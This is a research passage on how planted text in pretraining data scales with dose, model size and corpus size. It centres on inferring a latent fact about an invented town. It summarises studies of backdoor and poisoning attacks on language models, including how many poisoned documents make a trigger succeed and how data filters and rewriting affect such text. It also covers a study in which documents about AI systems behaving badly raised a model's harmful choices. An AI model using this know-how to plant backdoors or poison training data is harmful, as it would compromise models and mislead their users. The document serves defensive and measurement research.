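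Their explanation is that the model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. Storing one more bit about the biographies helps in proportion to how often each fact appears. Storing one more bit about web text helps less and less as the model learns more of it. In their theory, an ideal learner stores none of the facts as long as

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,p < -F'(M)$$

where $r$ is the mixing ratio, $p$ is the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and $-F'(M)$ is how much one extra bit of capacity would reduce the loss on web text for a model of capacity $M$. Repetition at the same ratio changes neither side, which would explain why longer training failed.

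The theory also predicts that a model can learn more from a smaller set of biographies, and the team observed this. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing. When the team kept 56% of the biographies without changing their overall share of the training data, each appeared more often, and accuracy on the full set rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

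These mixing ratios are far above those in the dose plan, where all the inserted text, including controls, makes up 0.047% of the run. But the theory depends on the frequency of each fact, which differs much less between the two experiments. At a ratio of 30%, each biography made up about 0.9 parts per million of the training text, between the shares for a town with 1,024 fragments and one with 4,096. The planned models are much larger, and the threshold falls as models grow. However, the biographies stated their facts outright, so the models did not have to infer them.

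Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment with a ratio of 1%, in which some groups of people appeared much more often than others. They defined the threshold as the frequency at which recall first fell below 80%. A gradual curve can also cross 80%, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a sudden transition at low ratios.

Their results show that extrapolating a fitted curve to lower ratios can underestimate training time. They measured how long the small model took to recall 40% of the facts at ratios of 30% and above, then fitted a power law and an exponential to predict the time at lower ratios. At 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as the power law predicted and more than twice as long as the exponential predicted.

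### Curves that level off or turn down

The dose-response curve for leaked benchmark questions has a ceiling because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. For a 350-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, the advantage was 11 percentage points after 4 repetitions, 25 after 12, 44 after 32 or 36 (the paper gives both numbers) and 51 after 144. Accuracy on the held-out questions was 45%, so the advantage could not exceed 55 points. The last, roughly fourfold increase in repetitions added only 7 points because the advantage was already within 11 points of that limit.

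The dose-response curve shifts downward when the corpus grows. Bordt and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on about 32 billion tokens, and it gained 16 points from 4 repetitions and 43 points from 144. In the shared run of Bordt and Pawelczyk, a model of similar size trained on 210 billion tokens gained 1 point from 4 repetitions and 19 points from 144. The two experiments used different question formats, but dilution and forgetting probably explain most of the gap. A dose-response curve therefore describes one model trained on one amount of text, and any report of a curve should specify the model and the amount of text.

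The shape of the curve is also hard to infer from low doses. The gain of 1 point at 4 repetitions comes from comparing 8,000 inserted questions with the 10,000 omitted ones, so its standard error is about 0.75 points by a rough calculation. A straight line from zero to the gain of 19 points predicts a gain of 0.5 points at 4 repetitions. The measured gain is consistent with both that prediction and no effect. When questions were inserted only early in training, Bordt and Pawelczyk found a lasting effect at the lowest and highest doses but not at those in between. They suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Subtracting each town's result in the twin run would remove most of such a difference.

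More repetitions can also make recall worse. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 58 billion tokens of web text, after removing passages that mentioned a fact's subject, relation and object together. They inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times and tested the models with four-option questions. As insertions increased, recall rose, then fell below that of models trained without them. Across models from 137 million to 3 billion parameters, recall peaked at fewer insertions in larger models. The peak came at more insertions when the training text was increased to 75 or 100 billion tokens.

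Lv and colleagues compared five formulas and chose the one that fitted best, with an R² of 0.97:

$$P(F) = a\,F^b e^{-cF}$$

Here $P$ is recall, $F$ is the number of insertions per fact, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The power of $F$ describes the benefit of repetition and the exponential describes the decline, so recall peaks at $F = b/c$.

The decline may have little relevance to scattered fragments. If each inserted sentence had about 10 tokens, 10,000 insertions of every fact would add 2.8 billion repetitive tokens, or nearly 5% of the corpus. Wei and colleagues kept their insertions far below 3% because earlier research had found that larger amounts of repeated text can damage a model. Lv and colleagues also used a single wording for each fact in their main experiment, so the models may have learned the sentence too rigidly to answer a question about it. They found that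 varied wording made little difference except in very small models, but they tested this only at 100 insertions. Because a decline is possible, there is another reason to use a two-sided test, and a reason to avoid formulas that can only rise.

### What a single dose can establish

Many pretraining experiments compare one dose with none. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training data. The documents described AI systems behaving either well or badly in situations resembling the test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They held out another 1,503 questions, for which they wrote no documents.

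| Documents added | Harmful choices, questions with documents | Harmful choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents are controls for each other, because they discuss similar situations and differ mainly in what the AI system does. The gap of 42 percentage points between them is therefore good evidence that the content matters. The fall from 40% to 6% also shows an effect on situations that the added documents did not target. But the documents describe the behaviour explicitly, so these results are not evidence that the model inferred a latent fact from partial hints.

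A single dose can't show the shape of the curve. A straight line, an S-curve that levels off well before 1% and a threshold just below 1% could all fit the same results at 0% and 1%. A tenth of the documents might therefore have a tenth of the effect, nearly all of it or none. Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. That could mean the full dose was more than enough, but it could also be because the model saw those documents most recently.

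### The closest published case to latent inference

The *Hubble* dialogues come closer to testing whether a model can infer a latent fact, and Wei and colleagues inserted them at several doses. The dialogues came from PersonaChat, a dataset in which pairs of people chat in keeping with assigned personas. According to the paper, the team chose it because even small models had leaked personas after training on the chats in early experiments. The *Hubble* models could hardly choose a speaker's persona from the username. When given the persona, though, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right username from ten 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times.

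The team tested both directions with and without an opening request for the speaker to describe themselves. The 34% result came from a prompt with that request. It is the highest result across many combinations of model, dose and prompt, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

The difference between the two directions may come from the scoring. To choose a username, the test compares the log-probability of the same persona text after ten different names, so the text's general likelihood cancels out. To choose a persona, it compares ten different texts after one name. Some of those texts are much more likely than others after any name, which could hide a weak association with the username. Comparing the log-probability of "Poland" across the eight towns in Zelbrin's group avoids this problem, and the shuffled control already requires that comparison.

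The log-probability of the correct persona also fell as the models memorised the chats more strongly, especially in the 1-billion-parameter models. This is plausibly because a model that has memorised a chat well assigns more probability to a line from that chat after the username, and less to a description of the speaker. A curve of raw log-probabilities would slope downwards here even though the 8-billion-parameter model had learned something about who said what, which is a good reason to plot the difference from wrong answers and controls.

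### Why more clean data need not weaken an effect

Benchmark contamination and memorisation both weaken when developers add more text around a fixed number of copies. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where adding text had the opposite effect. In one case, which resembles inference from hints, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 requests from a user called Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name used in the 1830s but not today. They then asked the model unrelated questions with Michael's name in the prompt and counted replies in the style of a 19th-century speaker.

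The rate was 8%. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use today, raised it to 72%, but it stayed low for prompts with other names. A similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B kept the total number of examples and training steps the same but included only 100 old names. The rate was 8%, compared with 77% for 600 old names.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Without the extra data, Michael's name and the request for a bird always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answer, and it tends to attribute the answer to the request. Requests without Michael and without old names resolve the ambiguity. The fraction of the trait that appears when Michael's name occurs in an unrelated conversation is

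$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples with the trait, $n_c$ is the number without it, and $q$ measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the request and to the name. With the values the team used for illustration ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 examples with the trait give $L = 0.03$ on their own and 0.76 after the addition of 100,000 closely matched ones. Unrelated text, with $q = 0$, leaves $L$ at 0.03.

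Zelbrin's name corresponds to "Michael" and the distance sentence to the request. Sentences about distances to other towns could help the model link the evidence to Zelbrin's name instead of to distance sentences in general. The data already includes such sentences, both about the other invented towns and in web text about real distances.

There are several reasons not to expect dilution to help in pretraining:

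- Most of the added text would have nothing to do with distances. General instruction data eliminated the effect in the bird experiment when it replaced the matched examples.
- In a related experiment with number sequences, adding clean data weakened the effect again once batches contained fewer than one example with the trait on average. Every dose in the plan is below that level for a single town.
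- Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and for language models they used only two small ones.

The result means that the kind of added text matters as well as the amount. An experimenter could resume training from one checkpoint several times with the same fragments about a few towns, adding unrelated web text in some runs and distances between real towns in others. If the gain falls only with the unrelated text, the fragments' share of the training text can't predict the gain on its own.

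### A worked fit

The following gains over the shuffled control, and the fits to them, are hypothetical. Suppose the model gives the right country a probability of about 0.001 when it has inferred nothing about a town. With 100 towns per arm and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between towns, each gain has a standard error of 0.07 nats.

| Fragments | Measured gain | Linear | Square root | Saturating |
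|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 16,384 | Not measured | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| **Fragments needed for 6.2 nats** | | **16,000** | **61,500** | **120,000** |

A gain of 6.2 nats would raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.5. All three curves pass through the last point. The saturating curve has $h = 1$, a ceiling of 6.9 nats, and a halfway point of about 13,600 fragments.

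The linear and saturating curves both fit the measured gains to within the error, but their estimates of the number of fragments differ by more than a factor of seven. Square-root growth clearly fails to fit between 1,024 and 4,096 fragments, where it predicts that the gain only doubles. Its estimate of 61,500 fragments assumes that growth slows to that rate beyond the last measured dose.

The experimenter should fit the curve to the gains themselves, not their logarithms, because some measured gains will be negative by chance and logarithms exist only for positive numbers. Leaving out the gains that aren't positive would make the low doses look more effective than they are. The fit should also weight each dose by the precision of its measurement. Repeating the fit on many random resamples of the towns gives an uncertainty interval, which the experimenter should report with the fit.

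Nearly all the information about the power-law exponent comes from the two highest doses, because none of the gains at the three lowest differs significantly from zero. The two highest give an exponent of 0.92, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.15, so the estimated number of fragments needed to reach 6.2 nats could be anywhere from 13,000 to 30,000, even if a power law holds exactly. The data are also compatible with a threshold anywhere below about 350 fragments. Testing for a threshold would take about 400 towns per arm at 256 fragments, which is enough to detect a gain of 0.10 nats.

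A higher dose would be more useful for predicting when the answers change. Eight towns with 16,384 fragments each would add 7.9 million tokens, and eight shuffled towns would add another 7.9 million. The standard error would be 0.25 nats, which is small enough to easily distinguish a predicted gain of 6.4 nats from one of 3.8, but not to reliably distinguish 3.8 from 3.2. The experimenter should record what each curve predicts before seeing the result, because a formula chosen afterwards could be made to fit almost any result.

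### Separating inference from other gains

The control arms need their own curves. The hypothetical gains below are relative to towns with no fragments, and the last column contains the gains used in the worked fit.

| Texts per town | Fact stated outright | Real fragments | Shuffled fragments | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
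| 256 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 6.6 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

Only the part of the gain that exceeds the shuffled fragments' gain depends on the distances being right.

Fragments and plain statements are best compared by the doses that produce the same gain. Here, 4,096 fragments have the same effect as 64 plain statements, and 1,024 have the same effect as 16, so each statement is equivalent to 64 fragments in both cases. Dividing the two gains at the same dose can mislead, because the gain from plain statements is close to its ceiling at high doses.

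If the ratio of fragments to statements is constant, the results for stated facts can help predict the rest of the fragment curve. The gain from stated facts starts to level off within the measured range, reaching 3.8 nats at 256 statements. If the ratio of 64 held, 16,384 fragments would also give 3.8 nats, as the saturating curve predicts, and the linear estimate that 6.2 nats takes 16,000 fragments would be far too low. If the ratio changed with the dose, the stated facts would be a poor guide, and the model would probably be using fragments differently from plain statements. For example, it might need several distances before it could use any of them.

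### What a flat curve means

A gain close to zero at every dose is informative only if the stated facts produced a gain, which shows that the test sentences work. In that case, the undiluted fine-tuning arm helps to tell whether dilution prevented the inference or the model can't make it at all.

A curve can also be flat because the real and shuffled fragments raise the probability equally, which would mean the model had learned the format and the names without using the distances. If the curve is flat but well above zero, the lowest dose may already have been enough to produce the full effect, or the real and shuffled towns may have differed before training. The twin run would show whether they had.

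A curve that stays flat at zero still puts an upper bound on the gain. With a standard error of 0.07 nats, a measured gain of zero at 4,096 fragments rules out a true gain above about 0.14 nats. If the gain grew linearly with the number of fragments, the model would need at least 180,000 fragments to reach a probability of 0.5. That estimate fails if there is a threshold just above the highest dose. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, recall was identical at ratios of 10%, 15% and 20% but exceeded half at 45%, so a team that stopped at 20% would have seen no sign of the increase.

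## Extrapolating the curve to frontier models

A dose-response curve describes one model trained on one amount of text. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are much larger and train on much more text, and their data may contain a different number of hints about a fact. Predicting what they would infer therefore requires a rule for how the number of fragments needed changes with model size and training length.

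Suppose, following the linear fit for Zelbrin, that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 16,000 fragments in 210 billion tokens before it gives the right country a probability of one half. This starting point and every prediction based on it are hypothetical. The predictions are for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Wei and colleagues cite for Meta's Llama 3.

| Rule | Fragments needed in 15 trillion tokens | Share (parts per million) |
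|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 16,000 | 0.064 |
| Constant share | 1.1 million | 4.6 |

The rules affect the two worries behind the experiment differently. If an attacker plants a fixed number of fragments, their influence shrinks as the corpus grows only if the fragments' share of the corpus matters. Naturally occurring hints, however, tend to increase in number as the corpus grows. A developer's filter that misses 224 hints in 210 billion tokens would miss about 16,000 in 15 trillion. Under a constant-count rule, the larger model would then infer the fact and the smaller one would not.

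Both rules are special cases of a more general one:

$$N^* = N_0 \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{\gamma} \left(\frac{M}{M_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $N^*$ is the number of fragments needed, $D$ the number of training tokens and $M$ the number of parameters. The subscript 0 marks the run already measured. The exponent $\gamma$ describes how much dilution hurts at a fixed model size, and $\beta$ how much a larger model helps. A constant share means $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The count stays constant if both exponents are zero, or if they are equal and the developer increases parameters and tokens in proportion, so that the two effects cancel.

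### From poisoning rates to poisoning counts

Early work on pretraining poisoning stated the dose as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with the attacker controlling 0.1% of the tokens. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. One of the three biased models towards a product or a false comparison without needing a trigger phrase. The simplest attack, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked at 0.001%.

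Every model in that study trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens. A success at that dose therefore doesn't show whether the attack depends on the injected text's share of the corpus or on its number of tokens. Readers who assumed that the share mattered would conclude that an attack on a larger corpus needs proportionally more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion with a similar gibberish attack. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research found to make the best use of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much data. They trained each of these eight configurations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random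 seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

In all eight configurations, the attack succeeded with 250 documents but not with 100. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable the model's output is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and successful attacks ended with rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard ratio, and 0.00016% for the largest model.

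The two kinds of dose are closer in tokens than in number of documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain as much text as 7,000 of Zelbrin's fragments.

The "constant" number needed could also vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between configurations, if it always lies between 100 and 250. From 12 to 260 billion tokens, with model size growing in step, the number could then grow as fast as the 0.3 power of the token count. The same growth extended to 15 trillion tokens would turn 16,000 fragments into 57,000. The result makes a 71-fold increase implausible for this attack, but it doesn't show that the number would stay at 16,000.

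In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter *Pythia* model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The amount of clean text before the attack hardly mattered. At the same learning rate, about four fully poisoned batches were enough whether the checkpoint came from a quarter of the way through training, halfway or almost the end. Clean text after the attack slowly weakened its effect.

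In one exception, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, packing a large run's fragments into a few very large batches would have less effect than spreading them across separate batches, and extrapolating by tokens alone would miss the difference.

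The minimum number of documents also depends on what the model has to learn. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complex behaviour and found no effect from 250 documents in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, in single runs tested after post-training. The earlier result of 250 was for one simple behaviour, so it is no reason to expect that 250 documents would be enough for a model to infer a town's country.

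Dilution can seem to have little effect when the number of trait examples is well above the minimum needed. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer a user called Michael in German. With 500 examples of the trait, the effect weakened when batches averaged less than one such example. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even after they added 400,000 clean examples, which reduced the average to about half a trait example per batch. Testing only the larger number would have suggested that the count alone matters.

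### A preference without a trigger

A town's location should affect the model's answers in any context, without a trigger phrase. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which inserted short texts that openly favoured one company over a competitor. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with the inserted text making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The experiment measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

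The paper organises its results by share. At 0.001%, the increase over a clean model grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. A constant-share rule with no effect of model size would predict equal increases. Because the larger models trained on more text, they also saw more inserted tokens. Pairing up runs that saw similar amounts gives a more direct comparison of the two rules:

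| Inserted tokens (approximate) | Smaller model | Larger model at a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 million | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters: +11.1 points |
| 0.56 million | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

The two runs in each pair give fairly similar results despite the tenfold difference in share. The lower two rows are weak evidence, because the effect levels off at about 20 points, which any large dose would reach. In the upper two rows, the differences go in opposite directions. The scores come from only three pairs of companies, so a gap of a few points could easily be noise.

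This is the best available sign that the number of inserted texts needed can stay roughly constant for something other than a trigger. But the experiment increased model size and corpus size together, and the inserted texts stated the preference outright.

### Why *Hubble* shows dilution

The *Hubble* models separate the two variables. With model size fixed at 8 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues saw the dilution effect on nearly every test. They also found that, with 500 billion tokens and the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one. Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the general rule are therefore above zero.

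*Hubble* concludes that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Taken literally, this means that a text must make up the same share of any corpus to be memorised equally well, so the memorisation curve for 500 billion tokens should be the curve for 100 billion shifted right by a factor of five. Most of *Hubble*'s doses rise by factors of four, so the curves should be slightly more than one dose apart. A smaller shift would mean that $\gamma$ is below 1. The models and test data are public, so anyone could estimate $\gamma$ without training anything.

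The simplest way to reconcile *Hubble* with the poisoning results is to suppose that the two exponents cancel in the poisoning experiments. Larger models need fewer copies and longer training raises the number needed, and Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and training length together. *Hubble* holds the model fixed in its comparison, so nothing offsets the harm from dilution.

That explanation doesn't cover all the evidence, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data at a fixed model size. Their 600-million-parameter model succeeded with 250 documents in 24 billion tokens and failed with 100 in 6 billion. If the attack required a constant share of the data, the number of documents needed would have quadrupled between those runs, but it grew by at most a factor of 2.5. The results therefore rule out $\gamma = 1$ for this attack and are compatible with dilution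 having no effect. *Hubble* increased the data by a similar factor, five, and did find an effect. The remaining explanations are that the two studies measured different things or that their models learned different kinds of thing.

Measurement probably explains part of it. Producing gibberish is nearly all-or-nothing, and most successful attacks were far above the threshold. Some of *Hubble*'s tests measure small changes in loss, which would reveal a weakening that a count of successful attacks would miss.

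### Does a rare trigger resemble a latent fact?

The other explanation is that training on the rest of the corpus interferes with what the model learned from the injected text. A trigger is a string that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so almost no other text trains the model to continue it differently. The passages and biographies in *Hubble* consist of ordinary words, so every later document that uses those words adjusts the same parameters to predict different text.

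Zelbrin resembles a trigger in one respect, since the name appears nowhere else and nothing contradicts its location. In other respects the comparison is poor:

- Every poisoned document contains the complete association. An average fragment provides 0.07 bits of evidence for Poland over Austria, so the model has to combine many of them.
- The name consists of tokens that also occur in other words, and hundreds of other invented towns appear in sentences of the same kind.
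- Souly and colleagues tested the behaviour that the documents had demonstrated. The country sentences test a conclusion that no fragment contains.

These differences suggest that dilution would harm a latent fact more than a trigger. If the model forgets the distances from Delhi before it learns enough about those from Nairobi, the partial evidence may never accumulate. But this is a guess, since nobody has observed this mechanism in pretraining.

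The experiment could settle the question for its own models by including a harmless trigger, such as an invented code word that is always followed by the name of the same colour. Two models of the same size would be trained with the same doses of the trigger, the plainly stated facts and the fragments, but one would train on several times as much text overall. Comparing the two runs would give a separate estimate of $\gamma$ for each kind of injected text. If $\gamma$ is near 0 for the trigger and near 1 for the fragments, the poisoning results can't be used to extrapolate for inferred facts. If $\gamma$ is the same for the stated facts and the fragments, the large literature on stated facts would be much more useful for extrapolation.

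### A power law for the critical frequency

Gu and colleagues use their theory of limited capacity to derive a rule that includes model size. They assume that the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law, a power law in capacity $M$, which is taken to be proportional to the number of parameters:

$$F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

The benefit of extra capacity is the slope of this curve with the sign reversed, $A \alpha M^{-\alpha - 1}$. For a fact to be worth storing, its frequency $f$ in the training data must exceed that benefit, so

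$$f_{\text{critical}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha + 1}}$$

A larger model has already learned the more common patterns in web text. Devoting more capacity to those patterns would improve its predictions less, so it can use that capacity to store rarer facts.

To test this, the team used the experiment in which some people appeared more often than others, and compared the critical frequency, where recall reaches 80%, across model sizes. On logarithmic axes, it fell with model size along a line with a slope of −1.152. The team separately estimated $\alpha$ as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts a slope of −1.283. The two slopes agree well, given that the theory ignores how training works.

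Their test on real facts used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. Counting how often each fact occurs in a pretraining corpus is hard, so they used the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page instead. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the slope differed between families. Page views are only a rough stand-in for frequency, and models in the same family don't necessarily train on the same data, so the test is better evidence for a power law than for any particular exponent.

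Multiplying the critical frequency by the number of tokens gives the critical count. In the notation of the general rule, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is between about 1.15 and 1.28. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the count is nearly constant, falling as the 0.15 to 0.28 power of model size. Over the range that Souly and colleagues covered at 20 tokens per parameter, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, so it could stay between the 100 documents that failed in their experiments and the 250 that succeeded. At a fixed model size, though, the theory predicts a fourfold change in the count, which their data exclude.

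Applied to Zelbrin, the fitted exponent of 1.152 shows how much depends on the size of the model that trains on the 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Fragments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,900 | 166,000 |
| 107 billion | 140, as in the original run | 8,400 |
| 400 billion | 38 | 1,800 |

A small model trained for a very long time would need about ten times as many fragments as the original run, and a very large one would need about a ninth as many. Neither of the two simple rules accounts for this difference, because neither includes model size. But the fitted exponent is for facts stated outright, so applying it to latent facts is an assumption.

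The theory also assumes that training has gone on long enough for only capacity to matter. In a shorter run, the model may simply not have seen a fact often enough to learn it. The two constraints could both apply:

$$N^* = \max\left(N_{\min},\; f_{\text{critical}} D\right)$$

The first term is a minimum number of exposures and the second a minimum frequency. This combination is speculative, but it would explain why the number of documents determines whether a model learns a simple trigger from a few hundred of them, while Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn biographies that were repeated thousands of times but too thinly spread through the training data. It would also mean that the number of documents needed could be constant across short training runs, as observed, while longer runs need a constant share of the data.

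### When small models predict nothing

Gu and colleagues warn that measurements of small models on a small part of the data may be of little or no use for predicting how larger models behave. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters at each of four mixing ratios between 10% and 40%. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to some model size, then rose above 60%. A line fitted to the smaller models' results would have predicted near-zero recall for the larger ones too.

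The problem affects calculation as well as recall. The team took a mathematical corpus, replaced the documents that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, and mixed the corpus with web text. Success on new slope problems also changed abruptly with both model size and mixing ratio. If a relatively simple calculation has a critical model size, inferring a location from scattered distances may have one too.

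Log-probabilities help only partly, because the validation loss in the biography experiments showed the transition as well.

Fitted exponents can change even without a threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much randomly corrupted training data worsened a model's predictions on clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law in the corrupted share, but the exponent drifted during training and rose with model size. These exponents describe general prediction quality, so their values don't apply to inferring hidden facts.

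Their mathematical model, a form of linear regression on data in which extreme values are fairly common, may explain such drift. The more common the extreme values, the smaller the model's constant $q$. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the damage grows as the corrupted share raised to the power $q/(q+2)$. If the data first become abundant relative to the parameters, the power is $2 - 2/q$. With $q = 4$, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so doubling the corrupted share would multiply the damage by 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. An exponent measured at one ratio of tokens to parameters may therefore be wrong at another.

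### A procedure for extrapolating

A defensible design varies model size and corpus size separately. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, the two rise together, and we can estimate only the difference $\gamma - \beta$. Estimating $\gamma$ itself requires several runs at one model size. The following hypothetical set of runs varies both separately, assuming 40% utilisation as in the earlier budget.

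| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Use | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 25 billion | 140 | Fit | 20 |
| 550 million | 77 billion | 140 | Fit | 180 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 140 | Fit | 1,330 |
| 550 million | 25 billion | 45 | Fit | 60 |
| 550 million | 210 billion | 380 | Fit | 490 |
| 2.7 billion | 380 billion | 140 | Held out | 4,320 |

The total of 6,400 H100-hours is close to the earlier full budget, but leaves no compute for twins or repeated seeds. A team with enough compute for only one of the two budgets should first test whether an effect exists, then do the runs that measure how it scales.

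The analysis has five steps:

1. Inject the same doses, controls and wording in every run, and stop the fragments at the same fraction of training.
2. Exclude any model size that can't make the inference even after undiluted fine-tuning, using a criterion written down in advance.
3. For each run, estimate the dose that produces a gain of 1 nat. This keeps the comparison within the measured doses, unlike the dose for a probability of one half.
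4. Fit the general rule to the smaller runs, along with the constant-count and constant-share rules.
5. Publish each rule's prediction for the largest run before training it, then discard the rules that miss.

In the worked fit, 4,096 fragments produced a gain of 1.6 nats in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the largest run, which was held out, the constant-count rule predicts the same gain, while the constant-share rule predicts about 0.9 nats because the corpus is 1.8 times as long. With a standard error of 0.07 nats, this run would easily distinguish the two simple rules, provided that results don't vary much more between seeds than expected.

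Passing that test doesn't justify much confidence in a prediction at 15 trillion tokens. If the gain grows linearly with dose, comparing only the two largest runs would give the exponent relating the necessary count to corpus size to within about 0.2. Over a 71-fold extrapolation, that error alone changes the prediction by a factor of 2.4 in either direction. Including the 180-million-parameter run would reduce the factor to about 1.2, but only if a single power law holds from the smallest model to the largest, which Gu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

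The choice of curve creates even more uncertainty. The estimated requirement is 16,000 fragments with the linear curve and 120,000 with the saturating curve, although both fit the same data. Using the linear curve with a constant count and the saturating curve with a constant share gives a range from 16,000 to 8.6 million fragments. A confidence interval calculated from only one formula would leave out nearly all of this range.

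The experimenter should repeat the extrapolation with every combination of curve and scaling rule that passed the held-out test, resampling the towns and runs for each. The reported interval should cover all the results, even if it spans a factor of several hundred. Averaging the results into one number would require knowing how likely each combination is to be correct, which a few small runs can't establish.

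By the earlier calculation, an ideal reader would need about a dozen typical fragments to give Poland a probability above one half. No model, however large, can reliably do this with fewer unless it has other evidence. The hypothetical 1.5-billion-parameter model needs over a thousand times as many, so a better learner could improve on it greatly, and none of the scaling rules describes that improvement.

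### What open models can't reproduce

GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 even where it fitted the training documents no better, so scale may improve inference as well as memory. In the general rule, this would make $\beta$ larger for fragments than for stated facts. If the ability appears only above a certain size, small runs would give no estimate of it. Testing OLMo 2's larger models from saved checkpoints would extend the range, but those results should be plotted as a separate line because the models start with more knowledge.

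The final training data can also contain far fewer fragments than the web does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated what happens to short inserted texts in an open data pipeline. Of the pages whose inserted text survived extraction, only 5.5% passed all the later filters. A developer who counted fragments in raw web pages could therefore greatly overestimate how many end up in the training data. Frontier developers use their own filters, and an outside researcher doesn't know how many fragments would remain.

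Many developers also have a language model rewrite web pages as synthetic training text. In the same paper's tests, such rewriting preserved about two thirds of the inserted claims about beliefs but removed the signal from less natural strings. Distances might survive less often, since a summary could drop the figure, or more often if the developer generates several versions of each page. The extra versions would raise the dose without adding independent evidence.

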